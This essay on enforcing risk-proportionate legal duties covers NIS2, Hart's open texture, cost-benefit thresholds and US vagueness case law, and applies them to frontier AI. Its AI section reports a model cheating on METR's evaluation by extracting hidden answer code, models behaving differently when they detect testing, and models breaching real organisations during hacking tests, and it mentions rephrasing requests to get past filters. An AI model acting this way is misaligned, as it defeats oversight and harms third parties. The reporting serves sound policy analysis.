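# Enforcing Risk-Proportionate Duties When the Risk Cannot Be Measured Well

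## What is a proportionality duty, and what does enforcing one involve?

A proportionality duty is a legal duty on a firm to take measures whose strictness depends on the size of the risk the firm creates or faces. Such duties are common in safety and security law. Legislatures cannot list every precaution that every factory, reactor operator or water company ought to take, so they often require "appropriate" or "proportionate" precautions and leave inspectors and courts to decide what that means in each case. This is manageable when the risk can be measured. Without a measurement, a regulator who accuses a firm of having done too little has no agreed figure to judge the firm's efforts against, and the duty may not be enforceable.

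### One duty as enacted

Article 21 of NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, contains a typical proportionality duty. Member states must write the directive into national law and, under Article 21, ensure that "essential and important entities" (two tiers of operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health) take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" against risks to the network and information systems they rely on. The measures must also prevent or limit the harm that incidents cause to customers and other services.

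That wording and the paragraphs around it specify who owes the duty, what it protects, and which factors count in judging the measures: the state of the art, relevant technical standards, cost, the firm's size and exposure, and how likely and how severe incidents would be, including their effects on society and the economy. They also set a minimum list of ten items, including incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, staff training and access control. An operator with no procedure for handling incidents is in breach, and anyone can see that without estimating the risk.

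However, Article 21 leaves most of the practical questions open. It requires a level of security "appropriate to the risks posed", but doesn't fix that level or give a formula for weighing cost against severity. A hospital must manage its backups, for example, but whether it must make them hourly or weekly, and how fast it must be able to restore them, depends on the risk. The minimum list requires encryption and multi-factor authentication only "where appropriate".

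### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe this as the difference between rules and standards. A rule fixes what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves part of that to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separated this question of timing from the question of how complex a law is. A complicated tax code can still consist of rules, and a standard can be only four words long. In Article 21, the requirement to have a policy on risk analysis is close to a rule, while the requirement that the resulting measures be proportionate is a standard.

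*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), offers a reason not to write rules throughout. Rules work well, he argues, where one feature of an act almost always outweighs everything else about it. Killing is a crude example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Whether a precaution against accidents is worth taking depends more on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening at a road is usually wise and takes little effort, but the delay could kill a badly bleeding man who is being driven to hospital, and in some situations looking would not avert the danger anyway. The law of negligence therefore aims to avert substantial harm without requiring precautions that sacrifice too much else, and nobody can say in advance what it should require in every combination of circumstances.

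Hart described two techniques for such areas. A legislature can set a general standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and have an administrative body turn it into rules for each industry. He thought it may then be best to withhold sanctions until those rules exist. Or the legislature can leave each individual to do the balancing, subject to correction by a court, in which case the individual may learn only after the event what the standard required. NIS2 uses both techniques. It instructs the European Commission to set technical requirements for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses, and leaves many other operators to judge for themselves unless the Commission chooses to set requirements for them too.

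Hart also insisted that very general standards have clear cases. Some systems of work are so dangerous that no reading of "safe" could cover them. In the hard cases between the extremes, the official reaches a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Hart denied that each of these cases has a single correct answer.

### Open texture

Hart called the unsettled region "open texture", an idea Bix (1991) traced to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Waismann introduced it in a 1945 paper about language in general. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) restates the idea as follows. A word has open texture if there could be some object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a creature next door that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes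 back from the dead. Our established use of "cat" doesn't settle whether the creature is one. Even "gold", which seems perfectly defined by its spectrum, would be hard to apply to a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted an unknown kind of radiation.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases we already know about, and we can remove them by agreeing that a man is tall from 1.835 metres upwards. We cannot remove open texture this way, because we do not know which new cases will raise doubts. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of "mother", whose meaning was rarely in doubt until medicine allowed one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

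Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart traced the doubt to two handicaps that all lawmakers have. The first is ignorance of fact, because lawmakers can't foresee every object that someone might bring to the park. The second is indeterminacy of aim. The people who made the rule decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars in, but they hadn't considered whether it mattered more than letting children play with toy cars. When that question comes up, someone has to decide it, and the decision makes the rule's original aim more definite.

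The example resembles a real English case, *Garner v Burr* (1951), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses at length. A man had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court reversed their decision, reasoning that the law aimed to protect road surfaces and so covered anything on wheels behind a tractor.

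The American legal theorist Lon Fuller objected to Hart that nobody can apply even the clear core of a rule without knowing its purpose. His example, recounted in Schauer (2008), *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, was a group of patriots who mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the ban should cover it. This objection has less force against a duty like Article 21, because the purpose is part of the text that an official applies. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, made the narrower objection that Hart was wrong to think law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of its language. That disagreement matters little here, because the word "appropriate" is itself open-textured.

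In law, a term is open-textured if its wording leaves some cases unsettled and somebody must decide them when they arise. "Appropriate" is both vague and open-textured. It is vague about how often a hospital must back up its records, which a regulator could fix by writing "daily". It is open-textured because new cases can arise that no specified interval would settle, such as what the hospital must do if someone invents an attack that corrupts the backups themselves. A word is ambiguous if it has two separate meanings, as "bank" does, and context usually shows which one the drafter meant. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful options, rather than a property of words. An authority can have discretion over whether to fine a firm even when the breach is beyond doubt. Open texture tends to produce discretion because, in Hart's account, whoever decides an unsettled case is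 making a choice, though not necessarily an arbitrary one.

### Three things called proportionality

NIS2 uses "proportionate" in three ways, and arguments about enforcement go wrong when people confuse them. Article 21 requires a firm's measures to be proportionate to its risk. Article 32 limits the authority, whose supervisory and enforcement measures must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Courts have a developed test for limits of this kind, proportionality review, under which a public measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Articles 34 and 36 require penalties to be proportionate to the breach. For essential entities that breach Article 21, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The size of a particular fine within that maximum depends on factors such as the seriousness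 and duration of the breach and whether the firm acted intentionally or negligently.

Each use compares different things, so a regulator can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose a water company lets engineers log in to its pumping controls from home with only a password. Its measures are probably too weak for the risk. An order to replace the entire control system within a month could still be excessive if a second login factor would close the gap. The maximum fine might also be too severe for a first breach that the company fixed in a week. When a firm calls a regulator's action "disproportionate", the first step is to establish which of these it means.

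### Four acts of enforcement

Enforcing a duty also covers several acts, not all of which require the same proof. NIS2 lets authorities take four of these acts against essential entities, the higher of its two tiers.

The least demanding is a request for information. An authority can require a firm to hand over its security policies, other documents and data, and evidence such as audit results. It must state the purpose of the request and specify what it wants. It does not have to show that an essential entity has done anything wrong, or how large the risk is. For important entities, the lower tier, supervision starts only once there is evidence or indication of a breach. Supplying false or grossly inaccurate information about security measures is a serious infringement, however good the firm's security is.

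To order a change, the authority must identify a deficiency in what the firm is doing now and explain why the remedy fits. It must give detailed reasons and, except in urgent cases, first let the firm comment on its preliminary findings. It can then order the firm to comply with Article 21 "in a specified manner and within a specified period". This turns the open standard into something very like a rule for that one firm. If the firm ignores the order, any later dispute is about whether it obeyed, which is much easier to prove than whether its security was appropriate.

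Punishing a past breach is harder, because the authority has to show that the firm fell short before any order existed. Because the duty's wording is open, the firm's best defence is that nobody had told it what "appropriate" meant. It can also argue that the danger looks obvious only in hindsight.

The most drastic act is to restrict the activity. Under NIS2, an authority can temporarily suspend a firm's certification or authorisation, or ask the competent body or court to do so, and it can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive exercising managerial functions. It can do this only after milder measures have proved ineffective and the firm has missed a further deadline, and the restriction ends when the firm complies. Because the restriction is based on the firm's failure to comply, the authority does not need to measure the danger again. A law could instead let a regulator stop an activity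 because it is too dangerous to continue. The regulator would then have to prove the danger, and the lack of a way to measure it would be a much bigger obstacle.

### What measurement would supply

The European Union's *Article 21 Cybersecurity risk-management measures* (2022) defines "risk" as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, expressed as a combination of magnitude and likelihood. A proportionality duty also depends on how much a given safeguard would reduce either one. Here, "mature risk measurement" means a tested method for estimating likelihood, magnitude and the effect of safeguards, with estimates on which independent assessors roughly agree.

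Motor insurers can measure risk fairly well because they have claims records from very large numbers of similar drivers and can check their predictions against each year's claims. Rival insurers with their own records will usually arrive at broadly similar estimates. A first-of-its-kind technology has no such record, so assessors have to reason from scenarios, analogies and trials. Two competent teams can then produce estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude, even if neither has made an identifiable mistake.

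Suppose an accident would cost €10 million, and a safeguard costing €5,000 a year would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 1 in 100 a year, the expected loss is €100,000 a year and the safeguard saves €50,000, ten times its price. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is €100 and the safeguard saves €50, a hundredth of its price. Assessors who cannot tell which figure is nearer the truth cannot tell whether a firm that went without the safeguard was negligent or sensible. If the same safeguard cost €20 a year, it would be worth having in both cases, and assessors would not need to resolve the disagreement. Few laws reduce proportionality to expected losses like this, but nearly all of them make likelihood and cost matter in some way.

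Good risk figures would reduce what Hart called ignorance of fact, but not what he called indeterminacy of aim, because a probability does not determine how much money, convenience or innovation a society should give up to lower it.

### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws that now bind them, including the EU's AI Act, rely heavily on open-ended wording. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued for starting with broad principles. They reasoned that detailed rules could soon be out of date because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are still new, and regulators know less than developers do. They accepted that broad principles cost more to enforce, so they also proposed close oversight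 and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. They expected the regime to become more rule-based over time.

Not everyone thinks the bargain is a good one. In *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*, Inference Magazine counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety and security section of the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code by which developers can show compliance with the AI Act. It warned that the word might end up being defined years later by a junior official with none of the drafters' sense of proportion. It also conceded that no suitable toolkit for regulating AI development exists yet, and that precise answers written now could lock in the wrong regime. The critic and the advocates therefore largely agree on the state of measurement, but they differ over how much power a regulator should hold while measurement is still poor.

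## What about frontier AI risk cannot yet be measured, and when does that matter?

How far poor measurement weakens a proportionality duty depends on which measurement is missing and on how expensive the disputed precaution is.

To judge whether a firm should have adopted a safeguard, an authority needs four inputs: the likelihood of the harm, its severity, the effect of the safeguard, and its cost. For a safeguard that makes the harm less likely, the simplest version of the test requires the firm to adopt it when

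cost < k × (fall in probability × harm)

The product in brackets is the loss that the safeguard prevents on average. The factor k sets how heavily the law weights the comparison towards safety. With k = 1 a firm must spend up to the expected benefit, and with k = 3 up to three times as much. The British duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" also weights the comparison towards safety.

### Likelihood: what a model can do

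Most of the evidence on likelihood comes from capability tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's skill at software tasks as a "50% time horizon". A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours had an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.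 METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a scoring decision. Both extremes have some justification, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task but has shown some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses. That skill matters a good deal if the risk in question is hacking.

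METR still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The second judgment only required placing the model below a threshold, which METR could do without a reliable number. The evaluation was not fully independent, since OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the exercise as formal oversight.

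Capability tests also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and behave differently in the two, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model's open misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A regulator therefore can't assume that a fall in recorded misbehaviour means the risk has fallen.

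### Likelihood: what people can do with it

Even a perfect capability score would not measure the probability of harm. For many of the risks that worry legislators, harm occurs only if somebody wants to cause it, uses the model competently and then succeeds in the physical world. The best public evidence on the last two steps comes from biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for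 dangerous requests. Neither group was given a protocol, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

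The interval is this wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result does not prove that LLMs are unhelpful.

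Other results from the trial suggest a modest effect. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A regulator could use a figure like that upper limit, but it applies to LLMs from mid-2025, used by beginners who had four hours of training. The researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The laboratory work took about eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended, by which time developers had released newer models.

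### Counting incidents

Anthropic now has a count of one kind of AI accident, similar to the counts that motor insurers rely on. In July 2026 it searched its records for hacking tests in which its models had reached the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in total, across six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed.

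That is about one run in 23,500, or one in 47,000 if the four runs that hit the same company in the same test are counted as one incident. These rates are hard to generalize to ordinary use or other settings, because all six runs depended on a misconfigured, badly isolated test environment and the models lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic notes that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and draws only tentative conclusions about whether newer models behave better.

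The count was also incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search that covered about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. That search included a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic had not discovered until August. A developer with fewer resources, or less inclination to look, might have reported a lower rate simply because it found fewer incidents.

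### Severity

Anthropic's review gives the frequency of such runs but doesn't measure their severity. It describes effects, such as access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, but doesn't put them on a common scale or estimate the victims' losses. An authority therefore can't tell whether six such runs deserve more spending than one serious fraud.

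The gap extends to more familiar harms. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. The most extreme harms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, have no cases to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on harm traceable to AI are scarce in general, although the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. That bound applies to the conditions of those years, and it would mean less if a new model gave many more people the necessary skill.

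Assessing severity also involves choices that cannot be settled with data. To compare deaths, stolen records and damaged public institutions with a compliance budget, an authority has to express them all in the same unit, and two authorities with identical evidence could reasonably value the same harms differently.

### Modelling the whole chain

Nobody can observe the risk directly, so several groups have tried to estimate it from its components. Murray and colleagues define risk as the frequency with which a dangerous sequence of events starts, multiplied by the probability that it runs to completion and by the harm that results. They would like AI regulators to have a standard like the one in American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. They also survey other attempts from 2025. Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks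 into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real incidents to find the steps at which AI saves cyberattackers the most money. Righetti estimated how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled a given share of science students to make a dangerous pathogen.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers split each attack into steps and estimated how an AI model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. A computer simulation then combined these estimates into an expected annual loss in dollars.

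The estimates relied on judgement, and only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. These nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other scenarios, an LLM simulated five experts, and one real expert checked its answers for implausible values. Where both kinds of estimate existed, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the LLM's. The two sets of estimates were mostly similar for probabilities but differed for quantities, such as the number of attackers.

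Small disagreements grow quickly in a model like this because the factors are multiplied together. If each of four factors could be half its true value, the total could be a sixteenth of its true value. Some estimates also seemed to be plain errors. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure for risk without AI, apparently having ignored that figure. In two scenarios, the modeled risk was lower with current AI than without it, which the researchers attribute partly to the LLM's tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting data justified.

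Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They still defend publishing them, because experts can see from explicit figures where they disagree, whereas two people can both call a risk "significant" and mean different things. That seems right, and other industries moved towards quantitative methods this way. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes frontier AI risk modelling as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical sectors, and finds that researchers have hardly explored when expert estimates are a suitable substitute for missing data. The biology trial is a reason for caution, because forecasters predicted a success rate for novices with LLMs that was about five times the real one.

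### The effect of a safeguard

The effect of safeguards may be the weakest of the four inputs. Developers' safety frameworks typically require safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself under these frameworks, so nobody can know how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

Experts test safeguards by attacking a model and recording how often they get a harmful answer. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks have become harder, although users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The results depend on who the attackers are, how many rounds they get and which tools they may use. Failure to find a weakness doesn't show that the risk is low.

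A filter's block rate also doesn't measure how much the filter reduces harm. If a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests in a test, the probability of an attack might fall by much less than 95%, because a determined person can try again or switch to another company's model. When two filters are combined, their joint block rate depends on whether they miss the same requests. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when the same cleverly worded requests defeat both.

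A trial could measure some of this. Hong and colleagues compared people with unfiltered LLMs to people with none. A third group with filtered LLMs would have shown how much of the benefit to novices the filters remove. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. That may well be true, but it is the company's judgement about what would have happened in six runs.

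### The cost of a safeguard

A firm can add up the salaries and computing bills for a safeguard, but several of the larger costs are harder to measure. A later release can lose customers to a competitor, and a filter that blocks a would-be poisoner may also block a toxicologist. The firm holds most of the information needed to estimate these costs and has an incentive to estimate high.

Assessing the risk also costs money. Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert for their one ransomware scenario, and their process takes weeks or months. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. This precaution obviously delayed work, but Anthropic published no figure for the cost of the delay. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, add that regulators have no method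 for deciding when an evaluation's burden is justified.

### When the missing numbers change the answer

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident with an AI model would cause €1 billion of harm, and that experts' estimates of its probability in a given year range from 0.1% to 10%. A safeguard would halve that probability, whatever it is.

On the lowest estimate, the safeguard reduces the probability by 0.05 percentage points and prevents an expected loss of €0.5 million a year. On the highest, it reduces the probability by 5 percentage points and prevents €50 million. With k = 1, a safeguard that costs €0.2 million a year is worth having on every estimate, so a firm that went without it cannot use the experts' disagreement as a defence. If the safeguard costs €100 million, no estimate supports requiring it. If it costs €20 million, whether to require it depends on which estimate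 the authority accepts.

Even in the contested case, nobody has to establish the exact probability. The €20 million safeguard passes the test if the probability is above 4%, since half of 4% of €1 billion is €20 million. An authority that can show the probability is above 4% can enforce the duty while experts still disagree about whether it is 5% or 10%. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same form.

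Averaging the estimates moves the dispute from the probability to the choice of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which makes the safeguard worth €25 million and therefore required. The geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is 1%, which makes the safeguard worth €5 million and therefore not required.

Raising k to 3 moves the limits of the contested band to €1.5 million and €150 million. Measures costing between €0.5 million and €1.5 million become clearly required, and those costing between €50 million and €150 million, which nobody could previously demand, become contested. The band is three times as wide in euros, but its upper limit is still 100 times its lower one.

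Uncertainty about how well the safeguard works widens the band in both senses. Suppose the safeguard might reduce the probability by anywhere from 10% to 90%. With k = 1, the expected benefit now ranges from €0.1 million to €90 million, so the firm can contest even the €0.2 million measure.

| Assumptions | Required on every estimate below | Required on no estimate above | €0.2 million measure | €20 million measure | €100 million measure |
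|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, probability halved | €0.5 million | €50 million | Required | Contested | Not required |
| k = 3, probability halved | €1.5 million | €150 million | Required | Contested | Contested |
| k = 1, probability cut by 10% to 90% | €0.1 million | €90 million | Contested | Contested | Not required |
| k = 3, probability cut by 10% to 90% | €0.3 million | €270 million | Required | Contested | Contested |

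A higher k can therefore make up for poor measurement when a safeguard is cheap. With k = 3, the €0.2 million measure is again required under every estimate, despite the doubt about what it achieves. But a higher k also increases the number of expensive measures that the parties can argue over.

Uncertain severity has the same effect as uncertain likelihood, because the two multiply. If the harm might be anything from €100 million to €10 billion, then with k = 1 and a safeguard that halves the probability, the band runs from €50,000 to €500 million. Most precautions that a regulator and a large developer would think worth disputing probably fall inside that band.

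The lower limit also depends on which estimates count. If the firm finds a credible expert who puts the probability at 0.001%, the limit in the original example falls from €0.5 million to €5,000, and the €0.2 million safeguard is open to dispute because it now exceeds the limit. An authority can prevent this only if it can rule out estimates that are too low, just as a firm resisting an expensive demand has to rule out estimates that are too high. Experiments like the biology trial can help even when their central result is inconclusive. That trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 makes a tenfold effect hard to defend for the LLMs and novices it tested.

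Inside the band, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. A firm without the €20 million safeguard wins if the authority must show that the probability exceeds 4%, because the evidence is equally compatible with 1%. The firm loses on the same evidence if it must show that the probability is below 4%.

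## Can a duty be enforced if its exact content is unknown in advance?

Besides the missing figures, a firm that loses such a case can complain that nobody told it what the duty required until the authority accused it of a breach. This argument assumes that the state may punish a firm only if the firm had fair notice of what the law required, and that a duty to take "appropriate" measures gives no such notice. If both assumptions are true, the state can never punish a breach of that duty. American and European courts agree that punishment requires fair notice, but they usually hold that open wording can provide it. They make exceptions, and some of these matter most when a risk is hard to measure.

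### A risk standard that was too vague

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the best precedent for a firm making this argument, because the Court struck down a provision that depended entirely on a level of risk. Under federal law, felons who possessed guns faced up to 10 years in prison, or at least 15 if they had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. The law defined violent felonies to include burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any other crime whose conduct "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson received 15 years partly because of an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, which the government said met that definition.

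Two uncertainties together made the clause unconstitutional. Judges did not know how to estimate the risk, because they had to ignore what the offender had done and imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority had pictured a homeowner chasing the burglar, leading to a violent encounter, while the dissent pictured someone shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The clause gave judges no reliable way to choose between these accounts. Judges also did not know how much risk was enough, since the four listed crimes are not obviously dangerous to the same degree.

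Statistics didn't solve the problem with the clause. The justices had once relied on a report about offenders who fail to turn up for prison, but tens of thousands of other offences had no comparable reports, and the studies that did exist could be flawed or contradict each other. After nine years and five cases, the Court gave up trying to make the clause work.

A frontier AI developer could make both complaints about a duty to keep risk at an appropriate level, because estimates of the risk can differ by orders of magnitude and the law may not specify how much risk is too much. The developer could add that a law can be too vague to enforce even if some conduct obviously breaches it. When the government argued that some crimes are clearly dangerous, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1921 decision that had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand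 dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have broken the ban. In American law, therefore, Hart's point that every general standard has clear cases does not fully defend an open-textured duty.

The main reply is in the same opinion, where the Court said it did not generally doubt the dozens of American criminal laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk", because almost all of them apply to what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion. It also said that each of the two uncertainties might have been tolerable alone. A duty like Article 21 of NIS2 applies to a particular firm's actual backups and passwords, so a judge does not have to imagine a typical hospital.

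This reply works less well for frontier AI. A developer's tests and safeguards are facts, but the harm they should prevent depends on what other people might later do with the model. The justices objected to similar speculation about how an imaginary burglary might unfold. An authority would have a stronger case if it accused a developer of skipping a specific test on a specific model than if it relied on the general dangers of frontier models.

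A regulator also cannot dismiss the problem by saying that it imposes fines rather than prison sentences. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a clause used in deportation, which is a civil matter. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result in *Johnson* but distrusted the vagueness doctrine, noted that the Court had struck down laws for vagueness whether or not they carried penalties.

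### What a careful company should foresee

Two months after that decision, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a duty much closer to modern security law in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, had sued the hotel company Wyndham, alleging that hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, obtained card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued under a 1914 statute that bans "unfair" practices and doesn't mention computers. Congress later specified that the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits.

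Wyndham argued that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC expected. The judges replied that courts use this demanding test when they defer to an agency's reading of the law. Firms find such a reading harder to predict because the agency can choose a stricter one than the best reading, and its choice may depend on politics. But Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. A court would therefore interpret the statute without deferring to the FTC, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so this lower standard probably now covers more cases.

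A civil law that regulates business gives fair notice unless it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all. The Third Circuit read the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security, and the cost to consumers of better security. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct in breach. The judges accepted that there would be borderline cases and did not require anyone to put a number on the probability of an attack.

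The alleged facts made it easy for Wyndham to foresee that it could be held liable. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at all at critical points in its network, that it had left certain customer files unencrypted, and that one hotel's system had "micros" as both username and password. A 2007 FTC guidebook had advised against many of these practices, and an earlier FTC complaint against CardSystems had made closely similar allegations. The judges wrote that once hackers had attacked a second time, if not before, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find against Wyndham.

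This ruling came before any trial, and the judges did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. They also didn't know what remedy the lower court might impose, and they noted that penalties resembling criminal ones may call for stricter review, so it is open to argument whether the very large fines in recent laws do. The judges also conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied FTC complaints, and that the FTC's settlements, in which companies admitted no liability, offered little guidance. A firm working with a new technology may have even less guidance.

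The word "could" in the court's test matters when experts dispute a precaution's value. If some credible estimates support the precaution and others don't, a firm can easily foresee that a court could rule against it. The fair-notice argument therefore gives the firm little protection, and it must rely mainly on the authority's burden of proof.

### Why an order needs more detail than a law

Three years later another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, because it was too open-ended. LabMD's billing manager had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy, and the program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data-security firm, downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC eventually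 ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law, but the court still set aside the FTC's order. He imagined the FTC trying to enforce it. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert testifies that it does. Since the order doesn't mention x, the judge cannot find clear and convincing evidence that LabMD disobeyed it. If the judge demands x anyway, the FTC can return for y and then z, until the court is in effect helping the FTC run the company.

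A narrower order would have survived. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have told LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, a duty that a judge could check. The actual order contained some duties that were easy to verify, such as an independent assessment every two years, but the court vacated these with the rest.

Such open wording is acceptable in a statute but not in an order because of the limits on when the FTC can punish. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and penalties follow only if the company disobeys an order or breaks a specific rule. The order therefore has to give the notice that a penalty requires. An authority that can fine a firm directly for breaching the law, as authorities can under NIS2, does not depend on an order, but it still faces the problem of the two experts when it tries to prove the breach.

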